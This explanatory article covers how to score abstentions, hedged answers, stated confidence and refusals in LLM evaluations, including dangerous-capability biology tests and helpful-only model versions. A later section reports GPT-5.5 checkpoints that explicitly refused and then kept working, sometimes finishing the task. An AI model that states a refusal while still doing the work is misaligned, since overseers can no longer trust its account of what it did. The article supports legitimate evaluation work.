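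The full I-CALM prompt also asks for the model's confidence and adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues measure how well a model chooses its abstentions by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. For GPT-5 mini, adding the principles raised this difference from 0.38 to 0.44, which they interpret as better targeting. But sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2 with or without the principles, while the criterion (c) rose from about −0.6 to −0.3. The difference between the two rates changes with the criterion even if sensitivity stays the same, so the principles may only have made the model more cautious.

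To make a comparison that does not depend on the criterion, Zong and colleagues compared the full prompt with a threshold on stated confidence at matched coverage. The full prompt had a higher d′ in Llama-3-8B (1.34 against 0.70) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (1.17 against 0.99), but a lower one in GPT-5 mini (1.22 against 1.34). Better prompting can therefore help some models choose which answers to withhold. However, a model that has just said "I don't know" may then guess less accurately than it could, which would make its abstentions seem better chosen than they were. Overall forced accuracy changed only modestly between prompts, so this effect was probably small.

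Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had very different effects across models. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. This resembles the effect of Moon's added line. The results conflict on whether stated stakes matter at all, since the four frontier models in the *Nature* paper abstained more at higher thresholds. The I-CALM results suggest that rewards may work better than penalties, but a small check in the *Nature* paper found similar performance with either wording. The studies also used different models and questions, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

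### A free reply, then a forced guess

The evaluator should first give the model its deployment prompt and let it answer or abstain, then ask for a best guess on every question it declined. It is also worth forcing answers to a sample of the questions it answered, in a separate conversation, because answers can change between prompts. If many change, the forced and free results describe somewhat different sets of answers.

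Each free reply counts as correct, wrong, an abstention, or a refusal for another reason, such as privacy. Abstentions need particular care because many replies don't declare them in the first sentence. In Moon's study, an AI grader that read the whole reply found abstentions in 20.4% of replies to the rule without the added line, but only 12.7% of replies declared the abstention in their first sentence. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, a program that looked only at first sentences would have missed nearly all abstentions. To check the coding, Moon and a Claude model labelled a random sample of replies without seeing the grades. The AI grader matched the final labels on 97% of the sample, and a simpler program matched them on 84%.

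Three figures then summarise the results.

| Figure | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answered / all questions | How readily the model answers |
| Accuracy on answered questions | Correct free replies / answered | How far users can trust an answer |
| Forced accuracy | Correct free replies and correct guesses / all questions | How much the model knows |

If the model still declines some questions when forced to answer, the evaluator should report how many and count them as wrong. The evaluator can also use the forced guesses to compute the hit and false-alarm rates for answering, then calculate d′ and c from those rates.

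A plot of accuracy against coverage shows what other thresholds would achieve. To draw it, the evaluator ranks the forced answers by a measure of confidence, such as a token probability or the share of repeated samples that agree, and calculates the accuracy of the top-ranked answers at each level of coverage. For the three questions with chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, expected accuracy is 90% at a coverage of one third, 75% at two thirds and 60% at full coverage.

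Two reference lines make the curve easier to read. A random ranking gives a flat line at the model's forced accuracy. A perfect ranking stays at 100% until coverage equals forced accuracy, then falls because only wrong answers remain. The evaluator can also plot the model's free replies as a single point. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's point is at 36.8% coverage and 43.5% accuracy. At that coverage, random abstention would give an accuracy of about 22% and perfect abstention about 59%.

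If the point lies well below the curve, the model holds information about its own errors that it does not use when deciding whether to answer. If it lies on the curve but at the wrong coverage, only the threshold needs to change. The score for any penalty also follows from the plot:

average score = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)/(1 − t)

A model gains from answering only where its accuracy is above t. Answering all three questions in the example gives 1 × (0.60 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.6 per question, or −1.8 in total, as before.

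Wang and colleagues summarise a similar curve by the area under it. That area depends partly on forced accuracy, since even a random ranking of the answers gives an area equal to it. The area is therefore a poor way to compare how well two models' rankings separate right answers from wrong ones, unless their forced accuracies are close. The left end of the curve is also based on very few answers. With the added line, Moon's models answered about 40 of the 500 questions at t = 0.9, so an accuracy of 81% for one model would have a 95% interval of about ±12 points.

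To test whether a model follows a stated threshold, the evaluator needs to collect free replies at three or more thresholds, with and without a line that names the abstention reply. Coverage should fall as the threshold rises, and the model should rarely answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. If the added line changes coverage much more than the threshold does, the abstention rate mainly reflects the wording of the prompt.

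## Scoring hedged answers and stated confidence

Some replies fall between an answer and an abstention. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Possibly Canberra, though it may be Sydney". A grader could mark this correct because it contains the right answer, wrong because it also contains a wrong one, or not attempted because it doesn't settle on either.

SimpleQA's rules for hedged answers have changed. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, told the grader to mark a reply wrong if it contradicted the reference answer in any way, however tentatively. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lets a reply mention several candidates as long as it eventually commits to one, which the grader then marks. A reply that never commits counts as not attempted. The Canberra reply is wrong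 under the first rule and probably not attempted under the second, although a grader might read the order of the two cities as a commitment to Canberra.

The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts contradictory replies as wrong and replies too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. A reply that gives two candidate answers could fit either description.

Published results do not always show how often a model hedged. Haas and colleagues report a "Hedged" percentage for each model, including 64.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this is the share of questions not attempted, which counts both "I don't know" and an undecided choice between two names.

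### One hundred replies under four rules

Suppose a model gives a single, unhedged answer to 80 of 100 questions and gets 48 of those 80 right. In the other 20 replies, it names two candidates, with the more likely one first. The first candidate is right in nine of these replies, the second in five, and neither in six.

| Rule for the 20 hedged replies | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy on answered questions | Score with a penalty of 1 |
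|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if either candidate is right | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62% | +24 |
| Grade the first candidate | 57 | 43 | 0 | 57% | +14 |
| Wrong if any candidate is wrong | 48 | 52 | 0 | 48% | −4 |
| Not attempted | 48 | 32 | 20 | 60% | +16 |

A second model with the same knowledge might give only its first candidate, without hedging. It would get 57 right under every rule. The most lenient rule puts the hedging model five points ahead, because the hedging model gets two guesses at some questions, and the strictest rule puts it nine points behind. Grading the first candidate gives both models the same score, so it is the best of the four rules for comparing what models know.

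Counting hedged answers as not attempted can make sense if the evaluator wants to know how often users get a definite answer. But it lowers coverage to 80% and raises accuracy on answered questions to 60%, so the model looks more selective than it would if the grader counted the first candidate in each hedged answer.

### How graders respond to hedges

Even with a clear rule, a grader may treat a hedge as evidence against the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had already marked, added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the content, and had five language models grade them against a reference answer. The table shows two of the graders on 1,000 answers by GPT-4, 844 of them right. The d′ and c values, calculated from the published rates, describe the grader, with "correct" as the positive response.

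| Grader | Answers | Right answers marked correct | Wrong answers marked correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% | 1.56 | −0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hedged | 47.8% | 12.8% | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-70B | Plain | 94.8% | 32.1% | 2.09 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3-70B | Hedged | 91.8% | 23.8% | 2.10 | −0.34 |

Hedges made both graders less likely to mark an answer correct. The smaller one rejected more than half of the right answers when they were hedged. The larger one became slightly stricter but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Human graders judged the answers by their content, hedged or not. When the graders chose the better of two outputs, adding hedges to the stronger model's output switched more than 30% of their preferences to the weaker model.

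These graders are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including a preference for assertive answers, and found that even strong graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests that telling a grader to reward appropriate hedging can partly offset its preference for a confident tone. If the aim is to grade correctness alone, that instruction could bias the grader toward hedged answers instead.

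Hedges also make grades less consistent. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each reply ten times, and hedges and soft refusals were among the replies whose grades varied most. Wei and colleagues had read 300 replies and disagreed with the grader on only two, but those included replies of every kind, so the error rate on hedged ones could be much higher.

### Two kinds of sensitivity

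A hedge is useful only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. That depends on its type-2 sensitivity, also called metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well it distinguishes its own right answers from its wrong ones. Type-1 sensitivity is how well it distinguishes right from wrong answers about the world, for example true statements from false ones.

Type-1 and type-2 sensitivity are hard to compare directly because type-2 sensitivity partly depends on type-1 sensitivity. Stronger evidence makes the answers more accurate and also makes it easier to tell which ones are right. Psychologists deal with this by calculating meta-d′, which Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend for language models. Meta-d′ requires a task with two possible answers and a confidence rating for each answer the model gives.

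Suppose a model judges whether statements are true with a d′ of 1.39 and a criterion of 0, so about 76% of its answers are right. An ideal observer with the same d′ and criterion would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, with more confidence the further the evidence lay from the criterion. If the observer reported high confidence whenever the evidence was more than one standard deviation from the criterion, it would do so for 50% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong ones.

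Now suppose the model actually reports high confidence for 45% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. The evaluator looks for the d′ with which an ideal observer would produce those two rates, keeping the criterion for the answers at 0 and letting the confidence cut-off vary. The solution is about 0.86, and this is the model's meta-d′. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 0.86 / 1.39 = 0.62

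The model's confidence is therefore only as informative as that of an ideal observer with much weaker evidence. With more than two levels of confidence, usually no single d′ for the ideal observer fits all the rates exactly, so software finds the value that makes the observed ratings most probable. When the criterion for the answers, c, isn't 0, the calculation keeps c/d′ the same for the ideal observer as for the model.

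An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a value above 1 means that the ratings draw on information that did not influence the answers. This could happen if a model detected a mistake after answering. Servajean and Servajean caution that the M-ratio may not be fully independent of d′ or of a general tendency towards high confidence, although researchers long assumed that it was.

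### Why calibration error measures neither

Studies of model confidence often report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and gets 70% of them right, has a calibration error of 0. Its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust. Another model, also right 70% of the time, might state 90% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, although its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly.

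Calibration error does not measure knowledge, since a model that was right 40% of the time and always stated 40% confidence would have a calibration error of 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that rescaling a model's confidence afterward can reduce the error without changing the model. Calibration still matters to a user who must act on the stated confidence, because 90% is misleading if such answers are right only half the time.

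### Cacioli's study of four small models

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) added Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to the three models from his temperature study and used the same 8,000 questions and seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. He again measured confidence as the average log probability per token of the model's answer, not as a number the model stated.

The first version of the paper reported M-ratios between 0.85 and 1.05. Cacioli has since withdrawn them, because an open-ended question involves no choice between two responses from which to calculate a type-1 d′. The d′ in those ratios measured how well the log probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, which is already a type-2 question. The current version instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right the confidence signal removes:

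meta-I₂ᵣ = I(confidence; correctness) / H(correctness)

H(correctness) is the entropy of whether an answer is right, which measures how uncertain an observer would be if they knew only the model's accuracy. I is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I/H(correctness) is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if right and wrong answers can be told apart perfectly from confidence.

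By this measure, Gemma's confidence was the least informative on both sets of questions, and the most informative confidence from any model was about twice as informative as Gemma's. This difference matters when a system keeps only the most confident half of the answers.

| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the most confident half | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 |
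| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 |

Gemma was more accurate than Llama-3-8B-Instruct overall but less accurate on the half of the questions it was most confident about. An evaluator who compared only overall accuracy would have picked Gemma, the worse model for a system that can pass doubtful questions to a person. The new measure ranked the four models in the same order as the type-2 AUC, which is simpler and would have been enough here.

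For all four models, confidence was less informative on science and technology than on any of the other five subject areas. Gemma's meta-I₂ᵣ was 0.08 on science and technology and 0.28 on popular culture.

An earlier version had also reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Cacioli traced most of this pattern to the grading program, which had rejected many correct answers from the wordiest model. With corrected grades, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions, but the −0.80 is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. The correction was also incomplete. People who checked a further 630 replies from seven models found that 18.4% of the answers still marked wrong were right, so rankings of models with similar scores are unreliable.

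The corrected grades also fit the suspicion that grading errors caused part of the rise in AUC in his temperature study. With those grades, informativeness barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 in three of the four models and rose clearly only in Llama-3-8B-Base. However, the earlier result covered a wider range of temperatures.

### Confidence ratings and stated risks in larger models

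Servajean and Servajean used tasks with two possible answers, which suit meta-d′ better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

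| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | d′ | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| | M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| | Type-2 AUC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | d′ | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| | M-ratio | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | Type-2 AUC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | d′ | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | M-ratio | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | Type-2 AUC | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

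All the M-ratios were below 1, so the confidence ratings never reflected all the evidence behind the answers. In the first task, the three models judged sentences equally well, but DeepSeek's ratings were clearly less efficient.

DeepSeek's AUC fell from 0.80 in the first task to 0.57 in the third, while its M-ratio stayed at about 0.7. Its ratings became less useful mainly because it had weaker evidence about the sentences, not because it used that evidence less efficiently. Mistral's AUC of 0.55 may be low partly because it used essentially only two of the five ratings in that task. The AUC is the better guide to which answers to trust, since the M-ratio can be high even when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. The M-ratio is more useful for finding out whether a model could make better use of its evidence.

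In a second series of experiments, the prompt included a warning that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A cautious model should then need more evidence before giving that answer. When the warning switched from one answer to the other, GPT-5's criterion moved by 1.6 to 2.2, depending on the task. The other two models' criteria also moved in the right direction, but only by 0.2 to 0.7.

Sensitivity usually changed much less than the criterion. Of 27 comparisons of d′ between risk conditions, four showed a clear difference. The largest was 41%, for GPT-5 in the missing-"the" task, where the warnings changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. Servajean and Servajean tested only the direction of the criterion shifts, so the results do not show whether the models became cautious enough.

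Models may be more willing to change an answer than to withhold one, which would explain why these findings differ from those of RiskEval, where models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for errors rose. A model in RiskEval could avoid the risk only by not answering, whereas here it could switch to the other answer.

### How far to trust stated confidence

One objection to asking models for a confidence number is that they use few distinct values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that when six models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78–92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. Because these answers all have the same number, a confidence threshold can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

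A scale from 0 to 20 gave higher M-ratios than the usual 0 to 100 for every model. GPT-5.2's, for example, was 0.95 instead of 0.92. However, Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence numbers too, the method Cacioli abandoned, so these ratios do not show how much of the models' evidence their confidence reflected. The improvement suggests that the scale matters, which is worth checking with the type-2 AUC.

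Stated confidence can also be far too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), it averaged 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and some replies contained no confidence value that the program could read. An evaluator can rescale confidence that is uniformly too high, but rescaling can't make it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The wording of the request also affects stated confidence somewhat. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored its stability at 0.99 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer, and 0.91 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable, especially when they had to choose from a list of verbal expressions.

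Token probabilities, the obvious alternative, depend on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and calculated the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. They tested five open models on four sets of questions.

| Confidence measure | Average type-2 AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
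| Token probability after the question alone | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |

Stated confidence appears better than token probabilities when the probabilities are measured using the question alone, but worse when they are measured using the original prompt. The second comparison is fairer because it measures the probability in the context where the model wrote the answer. Token probabilities therefore have a moderate advantage in this study, but a badly chosen prompt can reverse it.

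Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. Stated confidence barely separated right answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answers. It may therefore be an unreliable way to choose between answers from different models.

Asking a model for its confidence can still be useful, because it works when the evaluator can see only text, and an AUC of 0.70 is well above chance. Stated confidence also appears to contain some information that token probabilities lack. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), activations just after the answer explained part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed almost the same when the penalty for errors changed, as it should, because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right.

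*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models can use their own confidence strategically, without relying on self-reports. It found increasingly strong evidence of this ability, though limited, in frontier models introduced since early 2024. Models therefore seem to have some usable information about their own errors, even if a stated confidence score from 0 to 100 conveys it poorly.

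### A grading protocol with three fields

An evaluator can avoid committing to one rule for hedges by recording the content of each reply, the strength of its commitment and its correctness separately. For the question about Australia's capital, the record might look like this:

| Reply | Committed content | Strength of commitment | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | Canberra | Full | Correct |
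| "Possibly Canberra, though it may be Sydney." | Canberra; alternative: Sydney | Weak | Correct |
| "I think it's Sydney." | Sydney | Moderate | Wrong |
| "It's either Canberra or Sydney." | None; candidates: Canberra, Sydney | None | Not graded |
| "I don't know." | None | None | Not graded |

The grader should first extract the answer from the reply without seeing the reference answer, which could influence which candidate the grader treats as the main one. The evaluator needs a fixed rule, such as taking the first candidate unless the model states a preference for another. If the model states no preference, the evaluator can ask it to choose in a follow-up question, and should store that choice separately, as with a forced guess after an abstention.

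The second step is to record the strength of commitment. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) provides a prompt that extracts the hedging phrases without the factual content. The evaluator can then place each phrase on a scale, such as the ten-level one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which runs from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Readers may disagree about where "possibly" belongs, so at least two people should code a sample. If the model is also asked for a confidence number, that number should go in a separate field, because it may not match the wording of the reply.

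In the third step, the grader should see only the question, the reference answer and the extracted candidate. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead shows the grader the predicted answer and tells it to ignore linguistic cues. Removing the hedge is safer because hedges strongly affected the smaller grader above. The evaluator can check the grader by adding hedges to some plain answers and seeing whether the grades change.

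With these fields, the evaluator can calculate the score under any of the four rules and test whether the hedges carry information. In the example of 100 replies, the model answered plainly in 48 of the 57 cases where its first candidate was right (84%) and in 32 of the 43 where it was wrong (74%). Treating a plain answer as the positive response gives a type-2 d′ of 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.29. The model hedged slightly more often when its first candidate was wrong, but 100 replies are too few to rule out chance.

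## Counting refusals in dangerous-capability tests

A refusal, unlike a hedged reply, usually contains no answer to grade. Asking for a best guess may only produce another refusal, because the model is declining to discuss the subject. This is a particular problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model could contribute to harms such as a biological or cyber attack. Developers train models to refuse many such requests, so the most important questions often go unanswered.

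Abstentions are some evidence of what a model can do. GPT-5-mini, for example, would have been right on only about 9% of the SimpleQA questions it declined. Refusals are much weaker evidence, because a model that knows the answer can refuse in the same words as one that doesn't. Refusing may require the model to recognise that a question is hazardous, but that takes far less knowledge than answering it.

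### One hundred questions and 52 refusals

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions on a hazardous subject. It refuses 52 of them and gets 30 of the other 48 right. If it had answered everything, its accuracy would have been:

forced accuracy = (k + qr)/n

k is the number of correct answers, r is the number of refusals and n is the number of questions. q is the share of the refused questions that the model would have got right. The evaluator cannot observe q, so each way of scoring refusals assumes a value for it.

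| Treatment of refusals | Assumed q | Accuracy | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong (raw score) | 0% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Count as blind guesses | 25% | 43% | 0.6 |
| Leave out (refusal-corrected accuracy) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.2 |
| Count as correct | 100% | 82% | 2.0 |

The raw score of 30% is close to the 25% that a model with no knowledge would get by guessing. It understates this model's ability because it assumes a q of 0, which would mean doing worse than chance on the 52 refused questions. That could happen only if the wrong options were unusually tempting, so 43% is a more realistic minimum.

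Refusal-corrected accuracy, k/(n − r), is correct only if the model would do equally well on the questions it refused and the ones it answered. But models tend to refuse the questions that seem most dangerous, which may be harder than the rest because they are more specialised, or easier because they concern well-known hazards.

A longer test would not solve this problem. With 48 answers, the 95% interval for the refusal-corrected score runs from about 49% to 76%. Ten times as many questions would narrow it to about four points either side of the score, but the range from 30% to 82% would stay just as wide, because its width equals the refusal rate.

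Leaving out refusals can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model answers all 100 questions and gets 55 right, including 34 of the 48 that the first model answered. Its score of 55% is below the first model's 62.5%, but on the 48 questions both answered, it scores higher, with 71% to the first model's 62.5%. The first model looks better only because it refused the questions on which the second was less accurate. Comparing the models only on questions both answered avoids this error but ignores the other 52.

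Repeated runs can help when a model refuses a question only some of the time. The evaluator should average the answered runs for each question first and then average across questions, because pooling all the answers gives less weight to questions the model usually refuses. Suppose a model answers one question in all ten runs and gets it right eight times, and answers another in two runs and gets it wrong both times. Pooling the 12 answers gives an accuracy of 67%, while averaging the two questions gives 40%.

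### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with its biological content filters switched off. The later checkpoint hardly ever refused, and it outscored every human expert on four knowledge tests, except one who had answered only two questions on one test.

| Test | Score | Refused | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score |
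|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.0% | 0% | None |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | 0% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| Human pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%; GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

Every model that beat the checkpoint on one of these tests had refused more of that test than the checkpoint did. On the human pathogen test, Opus 4's score is based on the less than a tenth of the test that it answered. Its raw score, which counts refusals as wrong, must be below 10%, but if it had been right on everything it refused, its score would have been above 96%. That range is too wide to rank it above or below any other model. SecureBio flags high refusal rates in its charts by fading the points for models that refused over a quarter of a test and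 adding a warning sign to those that refused over 90%.

The published figures are enough to estimate the other scores on the test of rare expert knowledge, assuming the checkpoint's 53.2% is also corrected for refusals.

| Model | Refusals counted as zero | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 53% | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 56% | 63% |
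| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 51% | 53% | 56% |

The checkpoint ranks last when refusals are left out and second when they count as zero. Even a 16% refusal rate can therefore reverse the order of models whose scores are a few points apart.

SecureBio also gave the checkpoint agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools such as web search and a code interpreter. For one set of three tasks, SecureBio published scores that counted refusals as zero and scores that excluded them. The checkpoint did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but did not beat the best earlier score on any.

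On a second set of nine tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining attempts. Refusals also limited the open-ended part of the assessment, in which three specialists spent about 22 hours questioning the checkpoints. The checkpoints often refused questions in two of the specialists' fields, which made it hard to tell how much they knew about those subjects.

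### Replies that refuse and then help

Some of the checkpoint's refusals still contained part of a solution. It partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at one agentic task, but it usually submitted a partially correct answer anyway. In another task, it declined to recommend a tool for the stated purpose, then listed several correct choices as generally relevant. In some attempts it explicitly refused, then kept using its tools, occasionally until it finished the task.

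SecureBio found that raw accuracy on several of the nine tasks was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal, so some refused attempts must have earned points. If refused attempts had earned nothing, a model that refused 80% of the time could have scored at most 20%. Refusal-corrected accuracy could not be calculated for one planning task, because every attempt contained a refusal statement and SecureBio excludes all such attempts, whatever follows the statement.

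The evaluator should grade the content of every reply and record separately whether it contained a refusal, as with hedged answers. If a reply contains both a refusal and a partial answer, scoring it zero or leaving it out would hide help that a user could have received. Leaving it out would also remove evidence of ability. A partial answer shows only the minimum the model can do, since the model may have held back the rest.

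### Testing a version without refusals

Evaluators can find out most directly what a model would have answered by testing a version that does not refuse, which they call a helpful-only model. SecureBio, which also calls it "railfree", defines it as a model with no external safeguards and no learned refusals.

SecureBio gave two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol a task about getting past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The launch candidate refused, as did other leading models with safeguards. The helpful-only version set the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task, although its method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. On its own, the launch candidate's result would have given a raw score of zero, no refusal-corrected score, and a possible range from 0% to 100%.

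A developer can make a helpful-only model by saving a copy before training the model to refuse, leaving the refusal examples out of a separate training run, or training a finished model further until it complies. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the first method is not always available, because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. No earlier version without refusals then exists, so the developers have to make a helpful-only model specially.

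A helpful-only model is meant to comply more readily than the released model but have the same ability. The usual objection is that its different training may also affect its ability. A helpful-only model that is an early copy lacks some of the released model's training. One given extra training to comply could lose other skills or, if that training includes good answers on hazardous subjects, gain new ones. The helpful-only score could therefore understate or overstate the released model's ability.

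Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some support to this objection. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published with the model. For several biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only copy because refusals would have lowered the scores. That copy still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous tasks. Expert testers also found that it made overoptimistic plans and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the final model too, but thought they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only copy. Anthropic still judged that the remaining refusals and underperformance did not significantly affect its conclusions.

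OpenAI gives results for both kinds of model in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. All four tests in the table involve predicting the outcomes of laboratory experiments.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein function | 0.40 | 0.35 | Astra |
| Entry of viruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | Helpful-only |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | Helpful-only |
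| Protein binding | 0.0% | 0.0% | Neither |

The differences are small and go in both directions, so they could be partly due to chance. None of them would have changed OpenAI's conclusion that the model stayed below its thresholds on these tests. On the protein function test, the helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the released model, and OpenAI reports the higher score. This is sensible for estimating the most a model can do, although picking the better of two noisy scores tends to exaggerate ability a little.

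An evaluator can check for side effects by comparing the two versions on questions that both answer. In the earlier example, suppose the released model gets 30 of its 48 answered questions right, and a helpful-only version gets 27 of those right, along with 26 of the 52 that the released model refused. The three-question gap shows roughly how much the different training has changed the model's ability, and it is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the helpful-only version had got only 15 of the 48 right, it would have been a poor stand-in for the released model. Its score on the refused questions gives an estimate of 50% for q, so the released model's estimated forced accuracy is (30 + 26)/100, or 56%.

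### Reporting results before and after mitigations

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards such as refusal training and filters. Tests without safeguards estimate what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed. This can happen because a user finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around them), retrains the model through a service the developer offers, or steals its weights. Tests with safeguards show how well they work, but give only a minimum estimate of the possible harm, since nobody can try every jailbreak.

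The proposal combines the two results as follows:

| | Released model refuses dangerous requests | Released model complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe, but later models will need stronger safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe behind a controlled service, with the weights kept secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

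A company that published only the results after mitigations could not distinguish the two cases in the left-hand column. The model refuses in both, but a stolen copy would be much more dangerous in one of them.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a July 2025 summary, Bowen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four models of the time. They tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make.

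| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same level of knowledge but differed greatly in how readily they complied. Bowen and colleagues describe the case study as a demonstration rather than a safety assessment. They had no access to versions without mitigations, so they used the mild questions as a substitute. The compliance rates come only from dangerous requests, so they do not show whether the more cautious models would also have refused harmless ones.

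In early 2025, companies rarely published test results from both before and after safety mitigations. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published both for o1, while Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only after mitigations. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version of Claude without reporting how often it refused. Meta had run some tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

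### Current system cards

Where refusals are common, OpenAI now usually reports both a raw score and a "refusal-adjusted" score, which counts refusals as correct. The table shows both for GPT-6 Astra on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, along with OpenAI's threshold for concern, which is based on human experts' performance. The refusal-corrected scores are calculated from the raw and refusal-adjusted scores, assuming that refusals earned no credit in the raw score.

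| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Refusal-corrected | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

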